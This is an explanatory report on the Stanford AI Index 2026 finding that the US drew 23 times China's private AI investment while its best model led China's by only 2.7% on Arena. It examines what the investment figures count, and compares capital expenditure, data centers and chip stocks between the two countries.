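# US private AI investment and China's near-parity in model performance in the AI Index 2026

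## What the AI Index 2026 reported and the question it raised

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). It covers research, investment, jobs, regulation, public opinion and the performance of AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out on 13 April 2026. Two of its findings about the United States and China were soon cited together. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. Yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7% on a public ranking.

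Together, the two numbers suggest that the US got very little for a great deal of money. Whether they support that conclusion depends on what each number measures and how large a lead anyone should have expected the money to produce.

### Who produces the Index, and from what data

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and published its first edition in 2017. A small team at Stanford compiles it under a steering committee led by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, the project's home page, calls the Index an independent initiative and invites gifts to support it. The committee includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* (2026), a third-party wiki page, lists Google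 and OpenAI among the funders. These companies build some of the models that the Index compares. These ties are probably not a large concern here, because the Stanford team took the numbers in question from outside databases and not from the developers.

Four data providers matter for the comparison with China, including Quid and Cloudscene. The investment figures come from a database of AI-related deals kept by Quid, a data company that is also on the wiki's list of funders. Cloudscene, a directory of data centers, supplied the number of facilities in each country.

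Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and the computing behind them, supplied the counts of "notable" models. Its staff pick by hand models that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attracted many citations, so the counts do not cover every model. Stanford HAI then assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. A model with authors in both countries can therefore count twice.

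The performance figure comes from Arena (formerly LMArena), a public website where visitors enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's rating from thousands of these votes, using a method also used to rank chess players.

### The headline figures

| Measure | United States | China | US figure divided by China's | Data from |
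| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 | Quid |
| Data centers, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 12 | Cloudscene |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 | Epoch AI |
| Arena score of the best model, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 1.03 | Arena |

Most news stories used the model counts in the table. They come from the original April version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which drew on Epoch AI's list as of 12 February 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to that list, and a revised edition of the report, with data from 22 April, has 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones, nearly the same ratio as before.

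In the Arena row, the best American model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the best Chinese model was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They were 39 points apart, which is 2.7% of 1,464, but the practical meaning of that gap depends on how the Arena scale works. For the other rows, Stanford HAI warned that private investment alone likely understates Chinese spending because it leaves out state-backed funds, and that a count of data centers ignores their size.

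In the fourth column, the American advantage falls from 23 times to 12 to 1.7 to 1.03, which is almost no advantage. This drop doesn't by itself measure how badly anyone spent the money, because the rows have different units. A sum of money or a number of buildings can be twice as large as another, but it isn't clear what it would mean for one model to be twice as good as another on a chess-style rating.

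Much of the attention went to how fast the figure in the last row had changed. In May 2023 the top American model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By February 2025 DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 1,400 points, five fewer than OpenAI's o1. Over the following year the gap fluctuated but stayed in the low single digits in percentage terms. On this basis Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the two countries' models "has effectively closed".

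### How money becomes a model

Several steps separate an investor's payment from a model's score on Arena, and most terms in this subject refer to one of those steps.

In March 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round at a $300 billion valuation. That is more than three times China's private AI investment for the whole year, as Quid counts it, so a few very large American rounds strongly affect the 23-to-1 ratio.

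The company spends some of this on salaries and data, and a great deal on *compute*, the computing power for building and running models. Compute comes from specialized chips, mostly designed by Nvidia. Since chips differ in speed, analysts count them by how many Nvidia H100 chips could do the same work. According to the Epoch AI estimates that Stanford HAI used, the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

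AI developers can rent chips or own them. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented, from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's bill for compute rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. Owners must pay in advance for the chips and for the buildings and power supply around them. This is *capital expenditure*, or capex, which means spending on assets that last for years. One example is Google's plan to invest $40 billion in Texas data centers and other AI infrastructure through 2027. Such spending is largely separate from the private investment in the table, even when the data center serves a company that investors funded.

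Once the company has the chips, it can start *training*. A model consists of a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first and longest phase, the chips process an enormous amount of text, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text better. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in runs of more than 100 days. Then, in a shorter phase, developers use selected examples and rewards for good answers to make the model useful and better behaved.

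*Inference* is running the finished model for users. A training run happens once, but every answer uses more compute, and within months a popular model can use more energy answering users than it took to train. OpenAI split its 2025 compute spending almost evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. This matters for the comparison with China because spending on serving more customers doesn't raise a model's score, so a company with many more users than its rival could spend far more on compute without having a better model.

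But using more compute at inference can also improve performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning systems", which do markedly better in mathematics, coding and science because they use extra computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer. So a developer with more compute can get better answers by training a stronger model or by letting the model work longer on each request.

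The developer then makes a business decision about the weights. It can keep them private and sell access over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude, or publish them so that anyone with enough chips can download the model, run it and modify it. A model with published weights is called *open-weight*. GLM-5, the best open-weight model on Arena in March 2026, was also Chinese. It came from the company Z.ai and had 1,454 points, only ten fewer than ByteDance's model. When a developer publishes weights, other people pay for much of the inference, and rival developers get a strong model to study and build on without paying to train it.

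Two companies with the same funding could end up with different amounts of compute, and two with the same compute could end up with models of different quality if one has better methods or data.

### The question commentators drew from the figures

Stanford's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), covered investment and performance mostly separately. It said under one heading that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" and gave the 23-to-1 investment ratio under another, with the warning about Chinese state funds. The full report links the two in a single sentence, which describes the convergence as notable because it came out of such different development environments and investment patterns.

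News outlets were less cautious. On the day of release, SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) omitted the "nearly" from its headline. Three days later, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* that China had changed perceptions of its ability to compete "despite fewer investment dollars". The article points to reasons other than investment, including China's ample electricity supply and an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers moving to the US. Both could affect the future of the competition, but they do little to explain the Arena scores of March 2026, since the US still had more AI researchers than any other country and more of them were still arriving than leaving.

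The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), published on 19 April, raised the question most directly. Its headline adds that China did this "despite spending 23 times less", and The Next Web asked whether the extra money keeps the US in front or Chinese developers have learned to keep up without it. The article ends by comparing a performance gap of 2.7% "and shrinking" with a spending gap of 23 to 1 "and growing", and leaves open which trend can last.

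Only one of those trends, the growing investment gap, holds up over the year before the report. American private investment rose by 160% in 2025 and Chinese by 32%, which implies that the ratio roughly doubled from about 12 to 1 in 2024. The performance gap had shrunk enormously since 2023, but the American lead grew from five points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Two snapshots of a ranking that changes with every major release are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that whether the performance gap appears to be shrinking or growing depends on the starting date.

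The headline's word "spending" is also much too broad for the Index's figure, which measures private investment in AI companies. A country's spending on AI includes government contributions and what established companies pay for data centers out of their own revenue, and the Quid figure covers neither in full. Further down, The Next Web did report Stanford's warning about Chinese state funds and acknowledged that the ratio "may be less dramatic than it appears".

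*美國 AI 投資逾 2859 億美元遙遙領先 中國模型表現差距卻不到 3%* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news story from the end of August, still led with the same two numbers, though it noted that they cover disclosed private investment and the performance gap between two particular models, not total national spending or general parity. In mid-September, the Associated Press cited the Index in a story about China closing the technology gap.

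Why did 23 times the money produce such a small lead? The question rests on three assumptions: that the two investment totals are roughly what each country spent on building models, that 2.7% is a small lead, and that so much extra money should have produced a large one. Any of these could be wrong, which would remove part of the puzzle. This report first covers what the investment figures count and how total spending and computing power compare, then how the models perform on Arena and other tests. It then estimates roughly how large a lead the extra computing power should have produced. Any difference between that estimate and the actual lead needs to be explained by what Chinese developers did.

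## Checking what the private investment figures count

The 23-to-1 ratio comes from one category in Quid's database of AI deals. That category includes makers of medical software and self-driving cars, but leaves out what China's largest technology companies spend on their own models. The ratio is therefore a reasonable guide to outside investment in each country's AI startups, but a poor guide to what each country spent on building models.

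### Which deals and companies count

The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* divides investment in AI companies into four kinds: private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, and public offerings. Together these totaled $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, including $344.7 billion (59%) in private investment and $214.4 billion in mergers and acquisitions. The comparison between the US and China uses only private investment.

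A deal counts as private investment if it is a private financing event, such as a venture capital or private equity round, and the company has raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The report's appendix gives 2015 as the starting year, but the difference has little effect on the 2025 totals. Quid takes most deals from Capital IQ, a financial database, and fills gaps from Crunchbase, which tracks startups. It then searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The published method does not separate funding for a company's AI work from funding for its other work.

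The appendix also defines a private placement as a sale of new shares or debt to selected investors, so some borrowing can count. A data-center operator that calls itself an AI company and borrows from a few private lenders could add billions to the total. On the other hand, 324 of the 5,505 deals in 2025 had no disclosed amount. The $66.5 million average deal size that Stanford HAI reports can be reproduced only if Quid excludes those deals, so they apparently add nothing to the totals.

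Quid probably assigns companies to countries by headquarters. The appendix mentions filtering by headquarters, but neither it nor the chapter states the rule. The chapter describes the US as "committing 23 times more than China", but under this rule the figure measures what American companies received from investors of any nationality. All of OpenAI's $40 billion round would count as American, even though the Japanese company SoftBank led it. If a startup moves from China to Singapore, as the AI agent developer Manus did in 2025, its later funding would not count toward the Chinese total.

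The private investment figures exclude several large transactions. OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of the hardware startup io was an acquisition, and the $1.5 billion that CoreWeave, an AI data center company, raised in March 2025 came from a public offering. Capital expenditure that a company funds from its own revenue is also excluded because it isn't a deal. It is less clear whether the figures exclude all state money. Despite the warning that they leave out state-backed funds, Stanford HAI's appendix lists governments among the investors in Quid's data. A state fund that joined an ordinary, publicly announced round may therefore already be in the Chinese total.

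### What fills the American total

Companies in California received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion, about 76%. Colorado came second with $19 billion and New York third with $13 billion. More than half the states received less than $100 million each. California raised almost 18 times as much as China, and the rest of the US raised about five and a half times as much as China.

The money was also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI's $40 billion round was 14% of the US total, and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September was almost 5%. Without these two rounds, the ratio of US to Chinese investment would fall from 23 to 19, so most of the gap would remain.

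The gap is widest for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. American generative AI companies received $163.6 billion and Chinese ones $1.5 billion, a ratio of 111 to 1. This looks like the fairer comparison, since Arena ranks generative models, but the Chinese figure may well be too low. Quid finds these companies by searching for "generative AI", "gen AI" or "generative artificial intelligence", and Chinese developers often go by other descriptions. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) lists the largest Chinese AI deals since 2023 for PitchBook, a company that sells data on private markets. Five of the listed companies develop large language models: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun. Their descriptions use phrases such as "large language model", "large-scale" or "artificial general intelligence", and none contains Quid's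 search terms for generative AI. Quid searches a different set of descriptions, so this doesn't prove that it missed these companies, but it shows that a keyword search could easily miss them.

The category is just as poorly defined outside China. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses Preqin data, puts worldwide venture investment in generative AI at $35.3 billion in 2025, about a fifth of Quid's $170.9 billion. OpenAI's round alone was larger than the OECD's total, so the OECD must either classify OpenAI as something else or count only part of the round.

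Stanford HAI breaks down private AI investment by field only for the whole world, so its figures don't show how much American investment went to fields far from frontier models. The largest category, at $143.2 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Even if all of it had gone to American companies, it would be only half of the American total. Data management, cloud computing, cybersecurity, AI agents, chips and creative tools are arguably close to the models too. The remaining fields received about $99 billion, or 29% of the world total. That includes $27 billion for health care, drugs and biotech, $17 billion for vehicles, robots and drones, and $15 billion for internet-connected devices, with smaller amounts for finance, defense, retail and other fields.

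Little of that $99 billion could have raised anyone's Arena score. Companies outside the US raised only $58.8 billion for all purposes, so if the categories don't overlap, at least $40 billion of the $99 billion went to American companies, and probably a good deal more. China's total also includes money that is unlikely to have raised Arena scores. The two largest deals on Tng and George's list went to Rokid, which makes augmented-reality gadgets, and AVATR, which makes electric cars.

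### How Chinese developers pay for their models

The most serious omission is the money that companies spend on their own models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which are among China's main AI developers, pay for this work largely out of revenue from advertising, online shopping, games and cloud services. If ByteDance gives its model team another billion dollars, Quid has no deal to record because ByteDance hasn't sold any shares.

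DeepSeek got its money in a similar way. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, Liang Wenfeng, and High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's chips and staff. Tng and George list a $700 million venture deal for DeepSeek in August 2025, with no valuation. If that entry is right, DeepSeek has taken outside money. But seven months before that deal, it had already released DeepSeek-R1, the model that came within five points of the American lead.

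American companies such as Google and Meta also build models with their own money, and the figures probably leave out more dollars for the US than for China. But the Chinese total is so small that the same sum changes it proportionally much more. Adding $10 billion to each side would lower the ratio from 23 to 13. The ratio would stay at 23 only if American companies' internal spending were also 23 times that of Chinese companies.

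The 2.7% performance gap is between a model from Anthropic and one from ByteDance. Anthropic has depended heavily on investors, and its 2025 funding rounds belong in the American total. ByteDance's budget for its model is mostly or entirely missing from the Chinese total. So the $12.4 billion that commentators set against the Chinese model's score largely went to other companies.

Some Chinese developers depend on investors, and they raised little by American standards. Moonshot raised $1 billion in February 2024, and Baichuan and MiniMax each raised between $650 million and $700 million later that year. OpenAI's round in March 2025 was 40 times the size of Moonshot's. Among companies that depend on investors, the American funding advantage may be even larger than 23 to 1.

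### Government guidance funds

Stanford HAI's own warning about the ratio concerns government guidance funds, which Chinese national and local governments set up to earn a return and promote industries they favor. The money comes from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks, according to the Stanford SCCEI research brief *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Stanford HAI estimates that the funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. That $184 billion is more than all the private investment Quid counts for China since 2013.

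Both figures come from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which combined two commercial databases of Chinese deals with company registration records. The funds put 73% of their money into other funds, which often invested in yet more funds, so the researchers had to follow shareholdings through as many as four layers. They linked more than 90% of the money to companies that make goods or provide services.

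The $184 billion estimate relies on a keyword search of the registered business descriptions of 80 million Chinese firms. The keywords included "machine learning" and "neural networks", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and the search identified about 1.4 million firms as AI companies. Government funds had invested in 9,623 of them. Quid, by comparison, counts only 1,766 newly funded Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025. A maker of factory automation equipment could easily match the keywords without meeting Quid's definition of an AI company, so the $184 billion is probably too high by that definition.

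It is also unclear when the funds spent the money, or whether they have spent all of it. Beraja and colleagues describe the $912 billion in one place as investments over the decade to mid-2023, and in another as the funds' total capital, which can include money not yet invested. The AI share doesn't quite match the other figures either. They put it at 23% of the amount invested, which would be $210 billion, but perhaps that percentage refers only to the money they could trace. They also warn that the underlying databases rely on public or self-reported deals and may overrepresent large and successful ones.

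Some of this money may already be in Quid's figures. Of the 9,623 companies, 4,115 also had private venture funding. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest financing rounds in Chinese AI. Tng and George count more than 140 Chinese AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025. If Quid recorded those rounds in full, adding the guidance funds to Quid's total would count the state's share twice.

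Much of the $184 billion may also not have reached the developers that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Government funds spread their money more evenly across China than private funds did, and the companies they chose had produced, on average, about a third as much AI software as those that private funds chose. Such companies don't fit the usual profile of a frontier model developer, though they grew quickly afterwards, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted. The data also end in mid-2023, only months after ChatGPT set off the race to build frontier models.

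As a rough adjustment, $184 billion spread evenly over 24 years is $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's $12.4 billion for 2025 gives $20.1 billion and lowers the US-to-China ratio from 23 to 14. This is only illustrative, because the estimate does not cover 2025 and the funds did not spend evenly; their AI investment has grown since 2015. If they spent nearly all the money in the final decade, the average would be $18.4 billion a year and the ratio would be about 9. The broad definition of AI and the double counting both inflate the estimate, so correcting for them would raise the ratio.

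A fair comparison should also count US public spending, but adding it makes almost no difference. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US government contracts and grants for AI at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year.

### Other years and other databases

The choice of years can change the ratio of US to Chinese private AI investment more than including the guidance funds does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) reported $109 billion for the US and $9.3 billion for China in 2024, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Those figures are consistent with the growth rates in the 2026 edition.

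From 2013 to 2025, American companies raised $757.3 billion and Chinese ones $131.8 billion, a ratio of 5.7. The US received 38% of its total in 2025 alone. Without that year the ratio is 3.9, so for most of this period the gap was much smaller than the headline figure. A decline in Chinese investment also widened the gap. According to PitchBook, Chinese AI venture investment peaked at $23.3 billion in 2021, fell to $7.8 billion in 2023 and was $10.5 billion in 2025.

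The databases give roughly similar totals for China in 2025, with $12.4 billion from Quid, $13.9 billion from the OECD and $10.5 billion from PitchBook. But PitchBook shows a slight fall from 2024, while Quid shows a 32% rise. For the US, Tng and George give no dollar total, only a chart of each country's share of AI deal value, which allows a rough ratio at best. The OECD's US figure is $194 billion, about $92 billion below Quid's. Part of the difference is probably that the OECD counts only venture capital, while Quid also includes private equity and some debt. The OECD's US-to-China ratio is 14 to 1, which matches the ratio adjusted for guidance funds only by coincidence.

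Over longer periods, the sources disagree about China's total. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank, reproduces OECD totals of $598 billion for the US and $276 billion for China from 2012 to 2024, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. The Chinese total is more than double Quid's $119 billion for 2013 to 2024. PitchBook's annual figures for China from 2016 to 2024 add up to $116 billion, much closer to Quid's total.

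| What the ratio compares | US, $ billion | China, $ billion | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 (Quid) | 163.6 | 1.5 | 111 |
| Private investment, 2025 (Quid) | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| The same, plus an average year of Chinese guidance funds | 285.9 | 20.1 | 14 |
| Venture capital, 2025 (OECD) | 194 | 13.9 | 14 |
| Private investment, 2024 (Quid) | 109 | 9.3 | 12 |
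| Private investment, 2013–2025 (Quid) | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 |
| Private investment, 2013–2024 (Quid) | 471.4 | 119.4 | 3.9 |
| Venture capital, 2012–2024 (OECD) | 598 | 276 | 2.2 |

The US is ahead in every row. But a single year of investment is the wrong period for a question about models that were on Arena in March 2026. Companies had probably not yet spent some of the money they raised in late 2025, and money from earlier years had paid for researchers, data and failed experiments that the new models built on. A total over several years fits better and gives a ratio between 2 and 6.

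Even that range covers only money from outside investors. Including ByteDance, Alibaba and Google requires a measure based on what companies paid for chips and data centers, regardless of where they got the money.

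## Comparing total spending, data centers and computing power

Capital expenditure is a better measure than venture funding of the resources used to train a model, because a startup may keep some of the money it raises in the bank or spend it on computing over several years. Computing power is a better measure still, because it doesn't depend on price, and Chinese buyers often pay more for the same computing.

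Capex and private investment overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. When investors fund Anthropic and Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, Quid counts the investment, and Amazon and Google count the chips as capex. Some money also goes back to the company that invested it. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend it on Nvidia's chips. An analyst at the Swiss bank UBS, quoted in *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025), said the leading Chinese developers have no such arrangements.

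Capex and chip stocks both cover more than training, though. They also include capacity for answering users, running search and advertising, and renting to other companies.

### Capital expenditure

Most estimates put American capital spending at 5 to 10 times China's. UBS, at the top of that range, expected the leading Chinese internet companies to spend about 400 billion yuan ($56.6 billion) in 2025, around a tenth as much as their US peers.

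A ratio of one to ten would mean that the American companies spent about $570 billion, which looks too high. Analysts forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet would spend an average of $94 billion each in 2025, or $282 billion together, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Meta and Oracle, the other two large American builders of data centers, can hardly have spent the remaining $290 billion, since Meta planned only $130 billion to $145 billion even for 2026. Unless the forecasts were much too low, the ratio for companies of this kind was probably nearer 7 than 10. The forecasts also cast doubt on Stanford HAI's statement that Google reported more than $150 billion of capex in 2025. If Google spent that much, the forecast total would leave Amazon and Microsoft an average of less than $66 billion each.

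Spending rose sharply in 2026, and faster in China than in the United States. The credit-rating agency Moody's expected China's leading technology companies to increase their spending from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion in 2026, and the six largest American companies to spend more than $785 billion. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, reports that Moody's put American spending at roughly six times Chinese spending, though the dollar figures give a ratio between 5 and 6.

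The research firm Rhodium Group reached a similar result in September 2026. It expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, according to *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). Rhodium put China's build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level, which makes the American build-out 5 to 7 times as large. Company accounts show a similar gap. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reported a combined capex of about $19.5 billion for the quarter to June 2026, while Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported $108 billion in their latest quarterly figures, about 5.5 times as much. That comparison excludes ByteDance and Amazon.

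The estimates differ mainly because they count different companies. Rhodium's 13 are all publicly listed, which excludes ByteDance, the developer of the best Chinese model in the Index. A team led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University included ByteDance and the three big telecom operators, and expected spending of 490 billion yuan for 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Bank of America estimated 700 billion yuan, or $98 billion, for the whole country, a fifth of the annual spending that the consultancy Bain expected in the US.

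The Moody's and Rhodium figures also cover different assets. Moody's counts all capital expenditure, which for Amazon includes warehouses and delivery equipment, while Rhodium counts only AI infrastructure.

The comparison also depends on the year chosen. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, Bank of Finland, 2026) cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies did in 2025. If Rhodium counted the same things in both estimates, the ratio fell by a third to a half within a year.

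The gap had been growing before that. *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, presents an article by the Jinduan Research Institute that puts the ratio of American to Chinese spending at 6 in 2020 and 10 in 2024. Over those five years, the American companies spent 8.5 times as much as the Chinese ones. But Jinduan compared four American giants with seven Chinese companies, which included the games company NetEase but not ByteDance, so the true gap was probably smaller.

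The relevant ratio for the models on Arena in March 2026 is the one for 2025 and earlier, which is between 7 and 10.

Capex also omits some spending, and leasing is the largest omission. The six big American companies have committed about $1.2 trillion to data center leases, including more than $820 billion for leases that haven't started. Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power abroad, and the rent generally counts as an operating cost rather than capex.

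Chinese state plans add less than the headlines suggest. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, noted that officials had announced about the same sum 18 months earlier and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year. Adding the full annual amount to Moody's Chinese figures for 2026 would lower the ratio of US to Chinese spending to a little under 4. This overstates China's spending, since the companies Moody's covers would probably build part of the network themselves.

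### Data centers and electricity

The number of data centers in each country is a poor guide to AI capacity. Cloudscene counts 5,427 in the US and 449 in China, and one of Stanford HAI's chapter highlights cites the US figure as evidence that the country "leads in AI data centers". But Cloudscene includes facilities of every size, whether or not they contain AI chips, so a small site that hosts company websites adds as much to the total as a campus built for AI training. The count also implausibly places China behind Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523).

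A list limited to the largest AI sites is much shorter. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 Epoch AI had found more than 60 very large AI data centers in operation or under construction around the world, three of them in China. The combined capacity of all the sites was equivalent to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide.

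Even these sites differ enormously in capacity, which a count of buildings doesn't show. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, runs a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Electrical capacity, unlike the number of data centers, takes their size into account. The US had 52 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and China had 28, a ratio of only 1.9, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Caixin Global. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Dividing these capacities by Cloudscene's counts gives an average of about 10 megawatts per American data center and 62 per Chinese one. Chinese facilities may well be larger on average, but a sixfold difference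 suggests that Cloudscene's directory misses many of them.

The ratio of 1.9 is no better as a measure of AI chips, because most of the data center capacity it compares isn't for AI. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all AI data centers in the world at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even if all of them were in the US or China, about 50 of the two countries' 80 gigawatts would serve other purposes, such as storing files and processing payments.

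The other reason is that China gets less computing from each watt, because older and less advanced chips need more electricity for the same number of operations. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculates from Epoch AI's data on chip owners that China has about 11% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts. In the same database, China's share of computing power was just over 5% at the end of 2025.

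Electricity is one of China's strengths, so a comparison based on it will tend to overstate China's position. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates China as the leader in energy, the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and the two sides' models as equal.

### Each country's share of AI chips

Chip counts are the closest measure of the computing power developers use. Epoch AI has estimated both who owns the world's AI chips and where the chips ended up, and the two estimates give quite different ratios between the US and China.

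Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had about a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Some chips are also used by companies that don't own them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of theirs.

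Epoch AI used customs records to trace where chips went, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. In October 2026 it estimated that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the US, about seven times the share in China (about 10%, including chips made there). The American share was still rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was considerably weaker.

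Neither estimate covers all the computing power that Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to cover it all by adding up chips from every source, including those in other countries.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
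| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk takes as the world total. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 10%. Including rented chips raises China's share to 14%. If the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, it has roughly 5 times as much as China, though ChinaTalk's error range would allow a ratio from 3 to 8.

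The smuggling and rental rows are the least certain. ChinaTalk raised its median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single news report about executives of the server maker Supermicro, who allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's median for smuggling through 2025 is higher, at 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from evidence of their resale in China, and the two overlapped substantially. To check ChinaTalk's total, a colleague worked backward from the computing that Chinese models would need for training and for serving users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't make either estimate precise.

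*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older source whose estimates still circulate, covered 500 known systems and gave the US about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, a ratio of 5. This method depends on finding individual systems, and China discloses little about its own, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on such clusters as a lower bound. The customs estimate is the better guide to chips inside each country because it doesn't depend on finding the data centers.

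### What a Chinese dollar buys

Capex ratios don't translate directly into chips because American export controls have prevented the two countries from buying the same chips at the same price since October 2022. Nvidia first responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same arithmetic speed as its leading chips but slower connections to other chips. After the US restricted those in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

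In the table, those H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, because the unit measures arithmetic speed. But the H20 also has fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for that work. China is therefore somewhat better placed to serve users than its share of computing power suggests.

American policy loosened for a time when, in January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider H200 sales to China case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so a million would increase the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China by more than half. ChinaTalk's estimate includes no H200s because the orders were still unconfirmed. The Council on Foreign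 Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, warns that three million H200s in 2026 would exceed what China could produce until 2028 or 2029. That is three times as many chips as IFP thought the rule would allow.

Chinese-made chips are the main legal alternative, and Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to about three-quarters of an H100, and the older 910B to about a third. These rates are based on the chips' specifications on paper, and real performance may be lower. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

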